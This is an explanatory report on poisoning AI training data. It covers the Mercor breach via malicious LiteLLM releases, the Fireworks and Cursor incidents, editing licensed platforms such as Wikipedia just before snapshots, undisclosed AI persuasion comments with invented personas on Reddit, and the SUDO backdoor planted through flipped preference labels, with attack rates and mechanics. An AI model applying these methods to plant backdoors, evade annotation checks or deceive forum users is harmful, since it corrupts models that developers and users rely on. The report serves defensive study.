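### How the breach unfolded

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by first attacking Trivy, a security scanner. On 27 March the group used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Programmers download LiteLLM 97 million times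 a month, an average of about 90,000 times every 40 minutes, though some of the downloads during the attack would have been older, safe versions.

The malicious code searched each computer it ran on for passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud storage, and sent them to a server the hackers controlled. Somebody then had to log in with the stolen credentials to take anything from Mercor.

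Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg confirmed on or before 2 April that the company was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Hagberg added that Mercor had acted promptly to contain the incident and that an outside firm was investigating.

Most of the other details come from the hackers. Lapsus$, an extortion gang that may have been working with TeamPCP, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. The samples suggest the gang had some real data but don't confirm how much it took.

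The Next Web breaks the data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It takes these figures from court filings and the hackers' claims. The court filings may not be independent evidence, since lawyers who sued within days of the breach could have copied the numbers from the hackers.

The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely by 4 April. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects with Mercor running. The Next Web also mentioned an investigation at Anthropic, which had not commented publicly.

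On 1 April a resident of Hawaii filed a class action in California, alleging that Mercor's poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports at least seven such suits. Some plaintiffs also object to how Mercor monitored its contractors before the breach, including by taking screenshots of their computers.

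### Could the intruders have changed the data?

The risk of poisoning depends more on whether the stolen credentials let the hackers change data awaiting delivery than on how much they copied. Mercor did not say in its statement to Fortune whether they could make such changes.

Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports any sign that the intruders altered data, or says that Mercor's investigators ruled this out. Hagberg said Mercor would communicate directly with its customers, so OpenAI and Anthropic may know more than the public.

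The attackers may have gained write access. An annotation platform has to save every label that workers submit, so its server needs a credential that allows writing. The malicious code probably collected such a credential if it ran on that server, but it may not have found one if it ran only on a programmer's test machine.

Lapsus$ had little reason to use write access, however. The gang wanted money and auctioned the stolen data on dark web forums. Tampering with preference pairs would not have made them more valuable to a buyer, and the publicity gave Mercor's customers a reason to check their data. Someone planting a backdoor would want the breach to stay secret. This argument applies only to Lapsus$, and others may also have had Mercor's credentials. TeamPCP collected the credentials and, according to Nolan, has said it intends to work with several extortion groups.

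This intrusion could not have affected data that developers downloaded before 27 March. Developers would need to recheck any data that was on Mercor's systems between that day and the day Mercor revoked the stolen credentials, even if Mercor delivered it months later. Mercor has not made the revocation date public.

Mercor could check finished batches by comparing them with backups from before the attack. Unfinished batches are harder to check, because workers were also making legitimate changes to them during the attack. Investigators would need logs of which account made each change to those batches, and an intruder with administrator rights might have deleted the logs.

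Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was more specific about tampering after an autonomous AI agent system broke into its servers in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that users host on the site). The statement indicates that the company looked for changes as well as theft, but it doesn't prove that nothing was changed, and it doesn't cover the internal datasets that the intruder reached.

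An employee can misuse access without stealing credentials. Forbes reported that Mercor's account lead for Anthropic was involved in a fraud in which contractors received more than Mercor billed Anthropic for several projects. Mercor said it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing. Forbes' sources said Anthropic didn't know about the incident. The fraud did not involve poisoning, but it is a reason to doubt that customers would always hear about misconduct by the people running their projects.

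### How stolen files could help a later poisoner

Even if the intruders changed nothing, the files they took could make a later attack easier. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed developers' labelling protocols and their criteria for selecting data. These could include rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain and the marks for each.

Suppose a rubric for the password question gives marks for recommending a salted hash, explaining why it is safer, and warning against plain text. A poisoner who has read the rubric can write a demonstration that earns every mark and also recommends a software package with a known flaw. A reviewer who follows the rubric would probably approve the answer, because the rubric doesn't cover the choice of package.

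Stolen gold questions would also help a poisoner. The annotator in the earlier example labels 1,000 preference pairs, 50 of them gold questions, and loses the job after missing more than five. An annotator who flips 300 labels at random will miss about 15 gold questions and almost certainly be caught, but one who knows which questions are gold can flip 300 of the others and miss none. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the pairs would still find about 30 wrong labels.

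Source code might reveal how the platform assigns work and which patterns make it flag an account. Slack messages and tickets might reveal which developer a nicknamed project is for, which would help an attacker target a particular company.

Worker records could help an attacker get an account. The Next Web reports that the stolen files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers. An impostor could use a scan of someone's identity document and a recording of their interview to try to pass as that person, perhaps with a faked video.

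The worker records are likely to stay useful to an attacker the longest, because contractors can't change their faces and their identity documents may be valid for years. Mercor can replace its gold questions and rewrite its rubrics, and most rubrics lose their value when a project ends. None of these files gives an attacker control over training data, which would still require getting an account, recruiting a worker or breaking in again.

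### The Fireworks and Cursor incidents

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for other companies. It isn't a data vendor, but its customers give it data and access keys. In October 2026, hackers stole some of both. The customers' accounts of what followed are more detailed than anything Mercor has published, and they show how an attacker can turn read access into write access.

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, traces its breach to Fireworks in *An update on our recent security incident*. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to an online storage folder. The folder held records of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. Cursor says that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy data from the folder.

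The key was read-only, so the attacker could not use it to poison the records. But a few records contained passwords and access keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of the Cursor staff's online tools and found more credentials there. One credential gave write access to the servers that deliver extensions (add-ons for the editor). On 29 October the attacker used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy.

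The copy was available for about 11 hours, and Cursor says at most 5,000 users may have received it. According to the Japanese version of its notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the extension collected information about the user's computer and tried to give the attacker a permanent way in. An error in the malicious code made part of this fail in nearly all cases.

Cursor says the attacker never reached its production systems or the code it ships to users. The attacker tampered with software, and Cursor reports no change to training data. Still, the incident makes read-only access less reassuring in Mercor's case. The data Lapsus$ claims to have includes source code and Slack messages, where programmers sometimes leave passwords. If Mercor's files contained working credentials, an intruder with read-only access might later have gained write access.

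Fireworks' statements changed as its investigation went on (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). In October, Fireworks said that an intruder had used its internal credentials to reach some customers' secrets, but that it had no evidence of access to their datasets or models. On 9 November, it said that the attacker had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights, the numbers that make up a partly trained model.

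The November statement also described a second intrusion, through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Fireworks as saying that the attacker reached its development machines and ran "an unauthorized workload". The attacker could therefore do more than read files, but Fireworks did not say whether the attacker could have changed customers' datasets. Fireworks temporarily disabled self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

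Fireworks also changed its account to Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. In *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion says that Fireworks told it on 2 November about a small theft, which turned out to involve only synthetic test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data. On 8 November, Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI.

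These revisions suggest that early statements about a breach deserve little weight, even when they are honest. Mercor made its statement within a week of the LiteLLM attack. Even if it had said then that nobody had altered any data, its investigators could have found otherwise a month later.

David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion affected Cursor, Notion and Uber, another customer that traced a data theft to Fireworks. Cursor does say that its own breach began at Fireworks, and it responded by cutting off Fireworks' access to every dataset it had shared.

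### Mercor by December 2026

Mercor kept growing after the breach. Meta had still not resumed work with it in late July, according to 茄子, but in November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach. Its other large customers evidently kept buying, perhaps because they had received private assurances or because no other supplier could provide as many experts. In either case, outsiders could not tell from those purchases whether the data was sound.

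By then Mercor faced a different dispute, over its sales to China. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more clients there, including Chinese AI developers. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 4 December) summarises a Forbes report in which the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

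The accusers compete with Mercor for contracts, so they have a commercial reason to damage its reputation. Mercor also appears to be a small part of this trade, judging by Foody's figure. At June's annualised revenue of $2 billion, 1% would be $20 million a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. If both numbers are right, Mercor receives at most about 4% of that.

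The dispute is mainly about whether Mercor passes American developers' methods on to Chinese buyers, for example by reusing a rubric or assigning experts who have learned what OpenAI looks for in an answer. Buying data from Mercor would not let a Chinese company alter what Mercor delivers to OpenAI. The purchases do expose Chinese developers to poisoning, since they cannot inspect the workers and systems of the American firms they depend on.

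ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the US government should help protect vendors like Mercor. It notes that the National Security Agency already offers cybersecurity services to defence contractors and that the FBI advises private firms on infiltration. Cybersecurity help would make another theft of credentials less likely. Advice on infiltration might be more useful against hostile annotators, although the FBI would struggle to advise on every applicant to a large vendor.

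### What a shared vendor means for several developers

When several developers use the same vendor, one breach can affect all of them. Suppose three developers each use a different vendor, and each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, there is about a 14% chance that at least one developer is affected, but only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are. If the three share one vendor, the chance that any of them is affected falls to 5%, but a breach then affects all three.

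The average number of affected developers is the same in both cases. Sharing a vendor makes breaches rarer but larger, provided attackers try equally hard either way. They would probably try harder to breach a shared vendor, because a vendor with three leading developers as customers is a better target than one with a single customer. But a large vendor can afford better security than three small ones.

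Using separate vendors also gives less protection than this calculation implies, because vendors often use the same software. The Next Web reports that LiteLLM is present in an estimated 36% of cloud environments. If a developer had split its orders between Mercor and another vendor, the same malicious code could have reached both.

Stealing from several developers through a shared vendor is easier than poisoning their data. One copy of Mercor's files could reveal the methods of several developers. To poison all of their data, an intruder would usually have to alter each developer's project separately, with changes that fit its prompts and guidelines, and each developer would then filter its own data. But if the vendor sells the same dataset to several customers, a single change to it would reach every buyer.

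Shared vendors also complicate the response to an attack. If OpenAI found poisoned pairs in a delivery, it might be able to identify the account that wrote them, but only the vendor would know whether the same account had worked for Anthropic or Google. The vendor would have to warn OpenAI's competitors about its own failure, and could lose their business by doing so. Secrecy agreements might also prevent it from telling them which customer had found the problem or what the poisoned examples looked like.

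## Licensed platforms that anyone can write to: Reddit, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

An attacker could reach several AI developers at once without breaking into a vendor such as Mercor, because almost anyone can write on three sites whose text developers pay for. These are Reddit, a network of discussion forums; Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions; and Wikipedia, whose articles some developers pay to receive regularly.

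### What a content licence buys

A content licence usually gives a developer a data feed as well as permission to use the platform's text. A developer that scrapes a website has to extract the text from web pages. In a feed, each post can arrive as a separate record with the author's username, the time of posting, the post it replies to and its score from readers' votes. If the contract provides for it, the platform can also notify the developer when somebody edits or deletes a post.

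Stack Overflow supplies data to OpenAI through its OverflowAPI service. In OpenAI's announcement, *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*, Stack Overflow chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar described the goal as "vetted, trusted, and accurate data". Users do most of the vetting by voting on answers and correcting them. The site has more than 59 million questions and answers, so some have had much less scrutiny than others.

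A developer with a licensed feed from Stack Overflow can be confident that a record came from the platform and that nobody altered it on the way. But the feed doesn't verify who wrote the record. The platform may know the author only by a username and an e-mail address, whereas Outlier at least asks its annotators for identity documents.

### The agreements in 2026

Reddit's relationship with Google has worsened. In July 2026, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026), Reddit was debating whether to renew its $60 million agreement with Google, because Google's AI search was reducing its number of visitors. In November, a Japanese newsletter, *RedditのGoogle契約は、売るほど自分の首を絞める構造だった* (アヨハタ, 2026), described the once close relationship as having collapsed. It is unclear whether the licence has ended. Even if it has, Google's existing models would keep whatever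 they learned from Reddit.

Investors had hoped Reddit would sign more AI licences. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that its shares fell 21% after it announced no new deals with its second-quarter results. Reddit can afford to wait, since it had $805 million in sales that quarter, mostly from advertising.

*Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit also planned to start testing a version of the site that requires a login in the last quarter of 2026, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it. Requiring a login would do little to stop poisoners, who already need an account to post, but it might make developers more dependent on licensed feeds for new Reddit text.

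OpenAI has its own agreement to train on Reddit's content, as Retraction Watch noted in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (April 2025). OpenAI's partnership with Stack Overflow dates from May 2024.

Wikipedia is different because anyone may reuse its text for free. Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service of the foundation that supports Wikipedia, mainly sells fast, reliable delivery of that text. The foundation charges companies like Google and Meta and slows down some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026).

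### The Stack Overflow protest

When Stack Overflow announced its partnership with OpenAI, some users objected to OpenAI training on their answers and tried to withdraw them. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, users can't delete their posts but can edit their answers, so some replaced their answers with protest messages. One user who did this to several highly rated answers said that moderators restored the original text within an hour and suspended the account for seven days.

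Stack Overflow moderators argued that posts are part of a collective work and that users may delete them only in exceptional cases, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024). Bilic Arar's *Do not delete* says that some users deleted contributions, though ITPro says they cannot do this. Stack Overflow temporarily banned these users and warned them not to delete anything after they returned.

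The protest shows that an established user can change text that AI developers pay for, including some of the site's most trusted answers. An answer on Stack Overflow keeps its votes when its author edits it, so for up to an hour a protest message had the score that readers had given to useful programming advice.

The quick response is weak evidence of how moderators would handle poison, because the protesters wanted people to notice and the moderators knew that a protest was under way. A poisoner could instead change one line of a code sample to use an insecure function. The answer would still look helpful, and many readers would copy it without noticing the change.

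The protest also doesn't show that altered text can change a model. OpenAI would have received the original answers if it copied them before the edits or after the moderators reversed them. Any protest messages it did receive had no trigger and were probably too few to teach a model anything.

### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

Researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich were studying persuasion, but their experiment was also a longer test of moderation. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

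The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes their method. For each post they chose, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A researcher checked every comment before it went up, and comments typically went up about 15 minutes after the original post.

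The researchers used 34 accounts to post 1,783 comments, which received more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas, according to 404 Media's first report, *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. That is about 15 comments a day and 11 upvotes per comment. Some accounts used invented personal histories. The Decoder found that one claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

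The researchers reported in their draft that the comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) calls the study methodologically weak, partly because some of the people it persuaded may have been bots themselves. The point about bots is a good objection to the persuasion claim, but it matters less for poisoning, because a bot's upvote raises a comment's score as much as a person's does.

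The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, according to the CMV Mod Team's post *META* (2025). When they published the post in late April, the earliest comments were about five months old. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company hadn't known about the experiment either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers wrote in their draft that no user had suspected the comments of being AI-generated.

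Reddit's automated spam filters did better than its people. They shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 were still active when the moderators went public. If all 34 had posted equally often, those 13 would have written about 680 of the comments. The true number was probably higher, because the shadowbanned accounts had less time to post.

The experiment is strong evidence that a small team can keep hundreds of machine-written comments on a moderated forum for months and win votes for them, but weaker evidence that the comments would have reached a training set. Of the 1,061 posts the researchers answered, 583 later disappeared, and a developer might discard replies to a missing post. Hundreds of the bots' comments also disappeared overnight after the moderators' announcement, so a copy of the forum made that summer would have contained fewer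 of them than one made in March.

Before the scandal, OpenAI had used r/changemyview posts to test how persuasive its models were, according to Retraction Watch. That doesn't mean OpenAI trained on the Zurich comments. If it did, they probably had little effect, because they covered many subjects and contained no trigger. Regular readers would be more likely to notice a repeated trigger than a series of unrelated arguments.

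### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly. About half of the edits they reverse last less than five minutes, so a poisoner who edited articles at random times would usually fail. But Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and instead offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a bad edit is in place when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live article a minute later.

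Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how often an attacker could time this attack, which they call frontrunning, correctly. Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each took nearly a day, and the programs that made them went through the articles in order of ID number at almost the same speed every time. If the previous snapshot reached an article five hours after it started, the next one would probably do so too.

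Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be captured in a Wikipedia snapshot to within about 30 minutes. They had to check these predictions against reconstructed capture times, which could be wrong by 27 minutes on average. An attacker therefore has to edit early enough for the snapshot to include the change, but late enough that no editor reverses it first.

The team estimated the attacker's chances by averaging (1 − *r*) × *e* over all articles. Here *r* is the probability that an editor reverses the change before the latest time the snapshot could have reached the article, and *e* is 1 if the attacker edits before the earliest such time and 0 otherwise.

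Suppose the snapshot reached an article between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit at 13:40 has *e* = 1 but must last 70 minutes to be sure of success. About 32% of reverted edits last more than an hour, so its value is a little under 0.32. An edit at 14:20 counts as a failure, even though it would have worked if the snapshot came at 14:45. Carlini and colleagues tried shifting all the edits earlier or later, and the best shift gave an average of 6.5%.

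Carlini and colleagues estimated from this that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The attacker would have to edit every article once to reach that share, and they acknowledge that limits on editing speed and IP address bans would prevent it. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit ends up in a snapshot. In a pretraining experiment by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get that many poisoned articles into a snapshot. Making them all in one day would take more than two edits a minute, which would be hard to hide.

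A careful attacker could do better than 6.5%, because the calculation treats every doubtful case as a failure and allows only one attempt per article. Carlini and colleagues also measured reversal times only for edits that somebody eventually reversed, so their figures leave out bad edits that nobody spotted. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that the encyclopedia's most popular articles are often very good but that editors don't consistently give the second tier the same attention.

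Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias the team examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues did not edit Wikipedia, for ethical reasons, and did not train a language model on altered articles. They did train an image-recognition model on a dataset of about 400 million pictures after replacing 1,000 of them, and the model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. That attack relied on buying expired web domains, so it doesn't show how altered Wikipedia articles would affect a language model.

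The effect would also depend on how much of the training data came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later, much broader dataset. A small share wouldn't protect a developer, though, if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned articles rather than their proportion of the data.

### How well moderation, votes and edit history protect a developer

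Moderators and editors are good at finding text that looks wrong. Stack Overflow's moderators noticed protest messages within an hour, and Wikipedia's editors remove vandalism within a day in 90% of the cases they eventually catch. But the Zurich comments looked like ordinary contributions, and human moderators missed them for months.

Filtering comments by votes gives limited protection against poisoning. A developer that kept only popular Reddit comments would have kept many of the Zurich comments and discarded some honest but dull ones. Attackers can also vote for their own posts from other accounts. A vote filter still makes poisoning harder, because the attacker has to write something readers like that also contains the trigger. A comment about teachers' pay that suddenly mentioned "the Larkspur project" would probably lose votes.

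Edit history is more useful because it lets a developer correct its copy later. Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit, so a developer can check whether editors reversed a change soon after the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They also suggest copying the articles in random order. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit made at a random time, unless the attacker kept restoring the edit. Neither change would stop an edit that no one recognises as malicious.

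A developer could also wait before using new posts. A 90-day delay would exclude nearly all the Wikipedia vandalism that editors reverse, but it would not have excluded the Zurich comments from November and December, because the moderators didn't reveal the experiment until late April. Once they had, a developer whose feed included usernames could have removed everything from the 13 accounts they listed.

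### Text for training and text for live AI search

People also post on these platforms to influence AI search, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while answering a question. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its headphones may only need a persuasive Reddit thread that the chatbot finds, and it may see results as soon as the search engine lists the thread. Changing a model through training data is slower and less certain, because the developer has to copy the thread, keep it and train a new model on it.

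404 Media said in its first report on the Zurich experiment that it had previously covered AI bots manipulating Reddit, usually for marketing. That is evidence of organised posting on a licensed platform, but marketers can profit from human readers and AI search even if their posts never affect training. Better evidence of an attempt to poison training data would be many accounts repeating an unusual phrase in threads few people read, or a burst of Wikipedia edits just before each snapshot.

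A post written for AI search can also end up in a training set if a developer copies the thread. If moderators later delete the post, chatbots will stop finding it once the search engine updates its index, but a model already trained on it will keep whatever it learned unless the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

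## A secret trigger planted through preference labels: the SUDO experiment

The cases at Outlier, Scale AI, Mercor and the licensed platforms show how poisoned data might reach a developer, but not how much of it a backdoor requires. Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured this for preference pairs in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They simulated an annotator who tries to make a chatbot abandon its safety training whenever a prompt ends with SUDO, the name of a command that gives a computer user administrator rights.

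The attacker could use SUDO themselves by adding it to any request that the model normally refuses, whereas a trigger like "the Larkspur project" would harm people who mention it innocently. Rando and Tramèr call the SUDO attack a universal jailbreak backdoor because it should work on every harmful topic, including those the attacker never poisoned.

### What the malicious annotator controls

The simulated annotator works in a pipeline like the one Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. The annotator writes a prompt that might provoke a harmful answer. A model without safety training generates two answers, and the same annotator marks the less harmful one.

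The attacker writes harmful requests, adds SUDO to the end of each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. Harmful requests look normal on the project because honest annotators write them too.

The attacker cannot write the answers or change other people's labels. The developer later reuses the attacker's prompts for PPO, but the reward model scores the answers at that stage, so the attacker can influence the scores only through the labels already submitted.

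### How flipped labels change the reward model

During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the following loss on each preference pair, where *r* is the score that the model gives an answer:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the answer the annotator chose scores well above the rejected one.

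Suppose the reward model scores a safe answer 2 points above a harmful one. If the annotator honestly chose the safe answer, the gap is 2, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the annotator flipped the label, the gap is −2, σ(−2) is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

The flipped pair also affects training more. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair pushes the scores, is 0.12 for the honest pair and 0.88 for the flipped one. But if only one pair in 200 is flipped and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, the 199 honest pairs together push about 27 times as hard in the opposite direction, so the flipped label has little effect.

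Because SUDO appears only in the flipped pairs, the reward model can learn to score safe answers higher on ordinary prompts and harmful answers higher on prompts that contain SUDO. This gives a low loss on both the honest and the flipped pairs, so the honest labels don't cancel out the poison as they would without a trigger.

### Corrupting the reward model with 212 conversations

Rando and Tramèr poisoned an existing dataset instead of recruiting annotators. They randomly selected some of the roughly 42,500 training conversations in Anthropic's public harmlessness data, added SUDO to the prompt in each, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

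The researchers trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the chosen answers from the harmlessness data and a companion helpfulness dataset. They then built reward models from these fine-tuned models and trained them on the harmlessness pairs.

The researchers tested a reward model by adding SUDO to every prompt in about 2,200 test pairs and measuring how often the model scored the human-preferred answer above the rejected one.

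| Poisoning rate | Poisoned conversations | 7B accuracy with SUDO | 13B accuracy with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 430 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with 212 poisoned conversations the 7B reward model already scored the wrong answer higher slightly more than half the time. The lowest accuracy an attacker could expect was about 27%, because the clean reward model matched the human labels on only about 73% of pairs and a complete reversal would flip all its rankings. Poisoning 0.5% of the data took the 7B model about two-thirds of the way to that reversal, and poisoning 5% took it almost all the way.

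Accuracy on prompts without SUDO stayed between 74% and 75% for every poisoned 7B model. A developer who checked the reward model only on ordinary test data would therefore have seen no warning sign.

### The chat model needed about ten times as much

To affect the released chat model, the backdoor also has to survive PPO, which adjusts that model to increase the following quantity:

average of *r*(prompt, answer) − β × drift from the starting model

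The starting model is the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. Drift is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as the new model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drift. Without the penalty, the chat model might produce only a few strange answers that happen to score well. Rando and Tramèr also included a term for predicting ordinary text, which helps the model keep its other abilities.

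The researchers evaluated the resulting chat models on 224 test prompts, with and without SUDO. A separate reward model trained on clean data scored the answers. They removed SUDO from the prompts before scoring, so that any difference in scores came from the answers alone.

At poisoning rates up to 4%, SUDO did not unlock harmful answers in general. At 5%, or about 2,130 conversations, the universal backdoor appeared in both the 7B and the 13B model, and it was stronger at 10%. Planting the backdoor in the chat model therefore took about ten times as much poisoned data as was enough to reverse most of the reward model's earlier judgements.

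The 5% figure is approximate. It is the lowest rate at which Rando and Tramèr saw a clear universal effect, but they tested no rate between 4% and 5%. They report the scores of the answers, not an attack success rate, and the models did not obey every triggered request at 5%.

The sample answers also show how crude these models were. One prompt came from a shop worker who wanted to steal clothes. With the SUDO trigger and 5% poisoned data, the 13B model suggested "wearing them and walking out of the store", while the 7B model produced a long, repetitive list of things not to take. The unpoisoned models answered "Sorry, what?" A backdoor in models this weak shows that the safety training failed, but it gives a criminal very little help.

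The samples also give some reason to doubt that the backdoor was well hidden. Rando and Tramèr found that average scores on prompts without SUDO held steady as they added poisoned data. But with 10% of the data poisoned, both models answered many of those prompts with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis is harmless, so it can score well, but a developer who read the answers would have noticed. Rando and Tramèr attribute such failures to the brittleness of RLHF in general.

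### Why the backdoor transfers poorly

Under PPO, the chat model has to produce a harmful answer to a SUDO prompt before the reward model can reward it. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to 2% of these prompts, and PPO uses each prompt once. The model would then produce about four harmful answers that could be rewarded with 212 poisoned prompts, and about 43 with 2,130. Rando and Tramèr likewise suggest that extra poisoned prompts help the model discover the rewarded behaviour.

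As Rando and Tramèr added poison, the gap between the reward model's reversed scores also grew. At low poisoning rates, many of these scores differed only slightly. The gap matters because PPO depends on how much higher one answer scores than the other, while the reward model's accuracy measures only which one scores higher.

The drift penalty makes this difference important. Suppose the starting model refuses a SUDO prompt 99% of the time and gives one particular harmful answer the other 1%. If the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer *g* points higher than the refusal, perfect training would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(*g*/β). With β at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2 points, its probability would rise from 1% to only about 7%. With a gap of 1 point, it would rise above 99%. A reward model can therefore score the harmful answer higher and still barely change the chat model's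 behavior.

Rando and Tramèr offer another possible reason, which they did not test. Annotators often disagree about which answer is safer, so RLHF has to work despite many wrong labels, and this tolerance may also protect it against deliberately wrong ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model learned from the same noisy labels and was easy to corrupt.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes the effect of poisoned preferences on the trained model as less direct and harder to predict than that of altered numerical rewards. Even without a separate reward model, a model can learn the poisoned preferences without reliably acting on them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with DPO learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the attack success rates were only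 30% and 7%.

### Why RLHF spread the backdoor to new topics

When the attack succeeded, the SUDO trigger also produced harmful answers on topics that did not appear in training. To test whether PPO was responsible, Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor did not generalize to new prompts and topics.

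A plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate particular answers, whereas a reward model can learn a general rule, such as "when SUDO is present, the more harmful answer is better". PPO then applies that rule to answers no annotator saw. Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is responsible for the spread. Their comparison supports this for their data, but it doesn't rule out that supervised fine-tuning could also produce a universal backdoor.

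Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a secret trigger with far fewer examples. They fine-tuned models on 24,500 demonstrations, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on harmful questions that the models had not seen in training.

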